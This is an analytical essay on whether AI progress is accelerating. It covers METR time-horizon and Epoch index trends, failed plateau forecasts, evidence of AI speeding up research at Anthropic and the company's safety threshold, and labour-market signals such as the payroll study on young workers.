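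The cause of the speed-up is hard to identify because its date is uncertain. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But o1-preview came out five months after the estimated break, and several non-reasoning models from mid-2024 were already on the faster trend.

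The way the trend lines were fitted may explain some of this. A trend line made of two connected segments can't show a sudden jump, so if reasoning models brought both a sudden gain and a steeper slope in September 2024, the fitted line would have to bend earlier to reach the higher level. With Epoch AI's slopes, a jump of just three points in September would move the apparent break back about five months, to April. In that case, METR's first note came six months after the real shift, and Time Horizon 1.1 came sixteen months after it.

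A second possible cause is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers may have used heavily before they sold anything called a reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for its time, which is consistent with this explanation, but developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to settle the question. Epoch AI also points out that more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more computation spent on each answer all came within a few months of each other. With only one break in the trend and at least three overlapping causes, the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

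### The forecast of a plateau

In early 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani looked at the same data and expected a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens up to an inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling, to METR's 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

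That comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. A curve that predicts zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes, adds only 29 to the total of squared errors. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes by six minutes adds 36. The best-fitting curve is therefore the one that follows the last few models, however badly it fits the rest. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had no later data to test it on. They wanted to show that the case for exponential growth was fragile.

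A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3 before June 2025 and 110 for xAI's Grok 4 after it, so an inflection that month implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had already reached 289, although METR's confidence interval was wide enough to include 200. The interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours (318 minutes), so the simple sigmoid had failed within weeks of its publication.

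Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats capability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data, and each technology follows its own sigmoid. If each new technology takes off as the previous one flattens, the product can keep looking exponential for years, levelling off only when the final technology does. Ge and colleagues proved this for a simplified version with evenly spaced inflection points. On METR's data, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was forecast to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

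This forecast was useful because it gave a date, but both curves were probably too low long before they were supposed to diverge. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and doubling every seven months gives just under five hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February. Progress did not plateau afterwards. According to Faisal, METR's November update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

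Epoch AI's index is also evidence against a plateau. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, up from the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the top score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Fable 5.2 also scored above the trend extrapolated from earlier reasoning models.

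Bogaart and colleagues say that one model is one data point. Scores also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166 before Epoch AI changed its statistical method. Whether Fable 5.2 belongs to a second acceleration is a separate question, which depends on METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses that estimate. Even a score of 169 would have been hard to reconcile with the plateau.

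Ge and colleagues' dated forecast failed, but a weaker version of their idea can still be defended. They allowed that a new breakthrough could restart growth, and a defender could argue that one arrived in time. Outsiders can't easily check that, and the claim that progress will flatten unless something new turns up could fit almost any result.

### Instruments that ran out of range

Those recent readings of METR's time horizon are near the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, only a few of the longest ones determine its horizon. Cotra adds that METR had often guessed the human times for those tasks instead of measuring them.

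Each extension of the task set narrowed the confidence intervals only briefly. On the original tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, a factor of 11. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a narrower interval under Time Horizon 1.1, from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a factor of just under four. Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 12 is more than a year of progress, so a second trend break in the spring of 2026 could easily have gone undetected.

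The next model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. METR could establish only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. This lower bound shows that progress has not stopped, but not whether its pace has changed, because METR would have reported the same bound for a horizon of 20 hours or 60 hours.

The public series then had no major update for about half a year. When Metavert read METR's time horizon page on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May, and the next major one came on 20 November. METR warns that it has limited capacity and may measure a model late or skip it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have more than tripled during the gap.

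The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range again with much longer tasks, though its title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America calls the human times for the new tasks estimates, which is understandable, since paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

Errors in the recorded human times now matter more. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Such errors mostly shift the level of the trend, but one bias could change its slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which would make the newest models look less capable than they are and a real acceleration look smaller. The public data do not allow a test of this bias.

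## Can outsiders tell whether AI is speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and much of that work goes into building the next model. If a model makes researchers faster, its successor should arrive sooner or be better, and should speed them up further. At first, this feedback loop adds only a little to an already quick pace, and a larger training run or a technique that people found unaided can add just as much.

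Faster coding also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI made the coding instant and changed nothing else, the researcher could do at most twice as much research. Experiments also need chips, so having more ideas to test may only mean a longer wait for chips.

AI companies hold the best evidence of a speed-up. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI tools first speed up coding under close human supervision, then AI takes over whole sub-tasks while people set the direction, and finally it runs complete research cycles alone. Four interviewees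 proposed tracking this path by the length of task AI can complete, from one or two hours at the time of the interviews to projects of 40 hours or more.

Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, because releasing them would help competitors and chips that serve customers can't run experiments. Others said companies need revenue and investors too badly to hold back their best products. The sample probably leans towards people who take seriously the idea that AI could speed up its own development, since only 25 of the 182 invited researchers agreed to talk and some had published on self-improving AI. But if the majority was right, an outsider who tests only public models will see each advance late.

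### Todd's reading in spring 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and two months later it released Claude Mythos Preview, which had striking hacking abilities. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd asked whether AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Whether the benchmarks showed a speedup depended on which models Mythos was compared with. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from internal benchmarks, and on that version Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months. Outsiders converted the score to Epoch AI's scale, got about 161, and found Mythos on trend. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data. They differed because the outsiders compared Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models as well as Anthropic's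 own.

Time horizons were no clearer. Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate, though well within the margin of error, and on trend or slightly below it at 80%. Based on the usual relationship between the two measures, Todd expected Mythos to reach about six hours at 80% and about 40 hours at 50%, which was longer than any task in METR's test.

Todd drew on Anthropic's own surveys of researcher productivity. The median answer from staff was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average answer for Mythos was four times. One of 18 researchers thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, though Anthropic suspected that such answers would become more cautious after discussion. Todd preferred an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.6-fold. Because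 progress also depends on computing power, Todd reckoned that this would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast.

The price of compute was a less familiar signal. If AI workers became nearly as useful as people, companies should bid up the price of renting the chips that run them. Todd estimated that a chip renting for about $2 an hour could run ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, while an American office worker costs around $50 an hour, so the rental price had plenty of room to rise. That price normally falls by about 30% a year. In the four months before Todd wrote, it rose by 30%, to roughly 46% above the old trend. Todd thought the jump might only reflect the popularity of new coding tools.

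Todd considered four explanations for Mythos:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large training run, which brings future gains forward but can't be repeated at the same rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which hinted at a model about five times larger.
- Models were learning general skills of planning and error correction, so that success on tasks lasting weeks would soon carry over to tasks lasting months. A reader objected that junior programmers who handle multi-week tasks well are still far from able to run a million-line project.
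- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers so much faster that progress had sped up.

Todd found the first two most plausible but concluded that it was too early to tell. Todd then listed five things to watch over the next three months: Mythos's 80% time horizon, the ECI scores of the next one or two big models, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of researcher productivity, and compute prices.

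### How the tests came out

Todd chose the 80% time horizon well, because METR's tasks were long enough to measure a horizon of six hours but not 40. However, METR's headline result for Mythos was only a lower bound of 16 hours at the 50% success rate, which was consistent with both an acceleration and the old trend.

Epoch AI's public index eventually rose above its trend, gaining about 19 points a year up to Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 14 earlier. The difference is real, but Fable 5.2 came out seven months after Mythos, and the rate depends on which two models one compares.

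The revenue evidence was mixed. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's share prospectus. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that growth slowed in the third quarter. Compute prices could hardly have settled the question either way, because demand from ordinary customers raises them just as demand from automated researchers would.

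That left the productivity estimates, which bear most directly on the feedback loop. These estimates improved, but the methods outsiders could use themselves had serious flaws.

### Asking people how much faster they work

METR had already shown how far self-reports can mislead. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

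METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the returning programmers' time per task by an estimated 18%, but the interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new programmers the estimated saving was 4%, and the interval again included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged these figures unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

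For example, suppose ten tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on seven of them and nine hours on the other three. AI then saves 34% of the total time, but if the programmer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. As AI becomes more useful, people withhold more tasks, so the trial understates the speed-up most when it is largest. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

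Staff surveys can be unreliable evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development. METR (2026) warned in its own survey that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. After the fourfold productivity figure for Mythos appeared, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people had spent answering it, and what the company's leaders believed. Without the question's wording, outsiders can't tell whether staff meant that they wrote code four times as fast or got four times as much research done.

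Counting code looks more objective. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, asked what this implies about research. In Kwa's (2026) simplest model, coding and everything else matter equally:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily coding and other work can replace each other, and the result barely changed. This is because researchers in the model divide their time sensibly, so the amount of code they choose to write reflects how much it is worth to them.

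Real researchers may not be so sensible, and eight times the code may not be eight times as useful. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing the eightfold rise by the middle estimate of 1.83 lowers the estimated gain in research output to about 2.1. Nate Rush, a METR colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave around 2.7 times as much useful code and a research gain of 1.6, which matches Greenblatt's estimate. Kwa's own central guess was about 2.5. A sample of Anthropic's code, which only Anthropic has, would help decide between these figures.

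### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR could not freely explore the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

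METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline starts around the time of the 2024 speed-up, so this would be a second acceleration on top of the first. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

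The interval reflects uncertainty within one analysis. When METR varied the analysis, for instance by treating the benchmarks differently, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end would mean hardly any acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Pooling models from all developers cut the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and fit Todd's suspicion of catch-up. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the pooled figure may be the misleading one. Some acceleration remains under either explanation, but the amount differs a lot.

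Outsiders could not have made the 1.9 estimate, because it depends on unreleased models. Including those models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument fails once the chart includes the unreleased models. A year earlier, the interviewees who expected the best models to stay inside the companies had described this difficulty.

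METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the estimate, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

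METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its overall conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

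Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on METR's word. METR is a fairly good source because it had no financial stake in the answer and the finding went against its expectations. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evidence that changes sceptics' minds is probably stronger than evidence that confirms what the investigators already thought. But METR examined only one company, mostly through tasks with clear answers, so its assessment provides little evidence about OpenAI or Google, or about work that is hard to score.

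### How much faster would researchers have to be?

A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, set out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. Let s be the share of past progress that came from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole of the extra progress, so they must improve

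(1 + s) / s

times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

| Share of past progress from algorithms | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times | 9 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | about 6 times |
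| Four fifths | 2.25 times | about 5 times |

Working instead from the gain in labour to the overall speed-up, and assuming that algorithms account for two thirds of progress, Greenblatt's 1.6-fold gain in labour gives an overall speed-up of about 1.2 times, the same as Todd's figure. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos gives an overall speed-up of only 1.7 times.

Outsiders struggle to estimate what share of progress comes from algorithms, because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some of this information on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶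 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. An outsider who overestimates compute will attribute to compute some gains that came from algorithms, and will look for the feedback loop in compute rather than in algorithms.

Kaplan's figures weaken Todd's explanation, an unusually large training run, but don't rule it out. They cover only "most" models, so Mythos Preview could be an exception, and nobody outside Anthropic can check. The figures also move the estimate towards the lower rows of the table, where researchers need less help from AI to double the pace.

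But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments depend more on chips than on labour, Cotra's method of squaring the speed-up understates how much extra labour it requires. If labour counted for only a third, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would need almost 16 times as much work from researchers instead of six.

Cotra thought the real requirement was probably about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each later one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. Cotra was struck by how closely the figures agreed but also stressed the uncertainty. The agreement is weak evidence, because such self-reports have been badly wrong before and the model used to estimate the requirement can give anything from about fivefold to 16-fold with reasonable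 inputs.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to extra compute or other inputs.

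In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but acknowledged that the speed-up might already have passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

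The public wording was literally defensible but misleading. The uncertainty METR later found is wide enough to make the difference between 1.97 and 2 meaningless, yet that difference formally decides whether a company has met its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

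Outsiders got a few other hints that autumn. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its late September documentation for Opus 5.5. In early November, the company said in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and a day later Cotra wrote that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on a reading of the assessment and the policy.

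On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. If METR's suspicion about the July models was right, the announcement came almost four months after the threshold was crossed.

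A threshold based on forecasts can give an earlier warning than one based on measurements, which is what Ansoff wanted from a planning system. But the warning is harder to check, because the forecasts are private. The day before the declaration, Anthropic published documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner explains, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An outsider would need to read both to understand the company's position.

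## Which signals show that AI use is changing work and the economy?

AI companies can use a new model on the day it finishes training. Other employers take months or years to adopt one, and any effect on jobs and output comes later still. Outsiders have more evidence about these changes than about AI research, because polls, company accounts and payroll records cover much of the economy. But interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic also influence these figures.

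### Why the economy reacts late

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay between a technology's introduction and its effect on productivity. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to pass half. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

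Firms don't need new buildings to use AI, so it should raise productivity sooner than technologies that required them. But a firm still has to find uses for AI, check its output, decide who answers for mistakes and change how people work together. This work costs money before it yields anything, and it can lower measured productivity for a while.

Aggregate statistics also move late because the affected jobs are a small part of the total. Suppose AI halves hiring in occupations that hold 5% of all jobs, and employers normally refill a fifth of those jobs each year. Total employment then falls by 0.5% in the first year, or by less if the people not hired find other work. A mild change in the business cycle could hide a drop of that size.

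The signals should therefore move in roughly this order:

| Signal | Why it moves early or late | What can mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs and surveys | One person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon | Changed survey questions; people who try a tool but don't rely on it |
| Spending and revenue | A firm needs a budget and a reason to buy | Falling prices; a changing mix of sellers |
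| Hiring in exposed jobs | Leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone | Interest rates, hiring booms, older trends |
| Total employment | Exposed jobs are a small share, and people move to other work | The rest of the economy |
| Productivity | Firms have to reorganise first | Data revisions; investment that statisticians don't count |

The order is a judgement and has exceptions. An employer may stop recruiting before it has bought any AI because it expects AI to do the work next year. But when a late signal moves well before the early ones, it is worth looking for another cause.

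### Usage

According to NORC (2026), an American polling organisation, the share of US adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 15% in April 2025 to 21% in November. The share who had never used it fell from about half to 38%. The November poll had 1,090 respondents. If the April poll was about as large, sampling error on the six-point rise is under two points, so the rise is very unlikely to be noise. Most of the rise had happened by August, and use then stayed level until November, so the last two polls alone would have looked like a plateau.

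A change in a survey's wording can also look like a change in AI use. In October 2026 Elliot Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that near-daily use had more than doubled. That same month Epoch AI began a monthly tracker with new wording. According to *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the questions now ask about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and the scale for days of use stops at "5 or more". Epoch AI warns that such changes may affect the answers. The tracker should give comparable results from month to month, but only from October 2026.

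Usage logs don't rely on people remembering how they used AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by occupational task, and separates conversations where Claude does the task from those where it helps a person do it. The index covers only one company's customers, so a change in who buys Claude can look like a change in how people work.

### Revenue, and two firms that never speed up

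Revenue is harder to distort, because customers rarely pay for something they don't use. Todd called it a favourite "benchmark" for that reason. But it can understate growth in use, because prices fall so fast. According to Stewart, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. A firm could therefore do the same work a year later for about a thirteenth of the money. Most buyers probably move to better models instead, but revenue can still fail to reflect a good deal of new use of cheap models.

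A second weakness appears when analysts add companies' revenues together. Todd excluded Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's, and found that frontier AI revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, which looks like a clear acceleration.

In a hypothetical example, Firm A starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Firm B starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year.

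| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of the total | Firm B's share at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 11 | – | 9% |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold | 22% |
| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9-fold | 45% |
| 3 | 428.8 | 1,000 | 1,428.8 | 6.4-fold | 70% |

Total growth rises every year although neither firm accelerates. The total grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by each firm's share at the start of the year:

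growth of total = 3.5 × (1 − s) + 10 × s

Here s is firm B's share. As s approaches 1 the total's growth approaches tenfold and stops rising.

Todd recognised this effect in the real figures. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth moved towards Anthropic's rate as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. Under the formula, total growth of 4.7-fold in 2025 implies that the faster-growing company began the year with about 18% of revenue and ended it with about 39%. If both companies kept growing at the same rates, the total would grow roughly sixfold in 2026. The change in mix accounts for the rise from 4.7 to 6, and the rest of the rise, from 6 to 8, would require at least one company to have sped up.

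Anthropic's growth did speed up, at least briefly. Todd put it at an annualised 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, meaning that revenue tripled in one quarter. Annualising raises the quarter's growth to the fourth power, which also magnifies the effect of any one-off contract or price change, so the 81-fold figure is weak evidence of the trend. Todd doubted that the pace could last because Anthropic could not get enough computing power to serve so many customers, and growth slowed in the third quarter. More usefully, Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it had few customers left to win from OpenAI. In a study that Stewart summarised in October, Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, so most of the mix effect had already happened. Further acceleration in the total would have to come mainly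 from faster growth at the individual companies.

### The gap for young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The paper follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It matches each worker's job title to an occupation, and each occupation to a score for how many of its tasks a language model could take on. It then divides the occupations into five groups by score.

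A simple comparison of exposed and less exposed jobs could mislead if exposed workers happened to be concentrated in struggling firms. So the economists compared groups of jobs inside the same firm. In simplified form, their regression is

log(expected number of workers) = a(firm, group) + b(firm, month) + c(group, month)

and they ran it separately for each age band. The term a allows a firm to employ many programmers and few cleaners from the start. The term b absorbs anything that hits the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract. What remains, c, is the change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed jobs at the same employer. It can't remove a shock that hits exposed occupations everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI.

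The study, first released in August 2025, found a 13% relative decline in employment since late 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, with no comparable decline for older workers. Data up to September raised the estimate to 16%. Fortune (2026) recalls that critics objected immediately. The result also unsettled people with settled views. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* about changing his position on the question again.

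In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June and reported a gap of 19%. This is a raw comparison without the within-firm regression, so it isn't comparable with the earlier headline figures of 13% and 16%. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen about 10% in the other three, a relative gap of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months.

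The within-firm estimate weakened in the August 2026 version, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes. When they applied the original sample rules to the new data, the decline for the most exposed group shrank by more than half, to about 5%, and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.26). The estimate for the second most exposed group held up at about 12%. This pattern fits poorly with AI as the cause, since one would expect the largest effect where exposure is highest. However, the exposure scores may not rank the top two groups reliably.

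The change is hard to see in the employment of young workers as a whole, which fell by only 1.9% in the sample because growth in less exposed jobs nearly offset the losses in exposed ones. It is even harder to see in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up under a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in their employment in those groups therefore takes at most 0.6% off total employment, which grew by about 6% over the same period. Accordingly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses from AI.

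The gap opened because employers hired fewer people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them, and separation rates fell across the board after 2022. Base pay also barely changed, so someone watching only for layoffs or falling wages would have missed the shift.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and older trends

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employers often freeze hiring when borrowing becomes more expensive. To test whether this explained the decline among the young workers most exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a measure of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. The decline stayed at 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Occupations that react strongly to rates, such as construction work, tend to have low AI exposure.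 The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the interest-rate measure comes from episodes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may understate how the 2022 increases affected office work.

The pandemic is a more serious rival explanation. Technology companies hired heavily during it and then cut back. But the result hardly changes when the economists exclude computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms. They also traced young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations back to 2018. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points more. If the fall were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped at about the 2018 level.

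The fall did not necessarily begin with ChatGPT. The relative decline averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022, and about 0.4 from then to June 2026. On these averages, a test for a trend break at ChatGPT's release would find none. The argument for AI depends on the decline having passed its old level, which means assuming that the pandemic explains the first period and something else explains the second. That may be right, but it is an inference about causes that can't be settled with the employment series. According to the November 2025 version, AI exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years, but the 2026 version reports some differences in trend before ChatGPT.

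The order of the signals raises a similar doubt, because hiring seems to have changed before AI use at work became common. The hiring gap started to open around the end of 2022. A survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that in late 2024 only 23% of respondents used generative AI for work every week and 9% used it daily, and use must have been far lower two years earlier. Employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, or the early adopters may have been the firms that hire many young programmers, but neither would explain a large effect in the first months very well.

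Controlling for education weakens the result more than any other control does. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point decline to 9 points. This adjustment is appropriate if graduates are struggling because pandemic schooling left them less prepared. But if AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

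Some findings fit AI better than other explanations. The declines are concentrated in occupations where the Claude logs show people delegating tasks to the model rather than using it for help, and this association is strongest for the youngest workers and weakens with age. The fall among exposed young workers is also steepest in the US states where people use Claude most. Neither interest rates nor a general hiring slump would obviously produce these patterns.

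It is unclear how far the figures apply beyond ADP's customers, because the firms in the sample tend to be large and exposed occupations are over-represented. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers gaining ground. That difference comes partly from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents.

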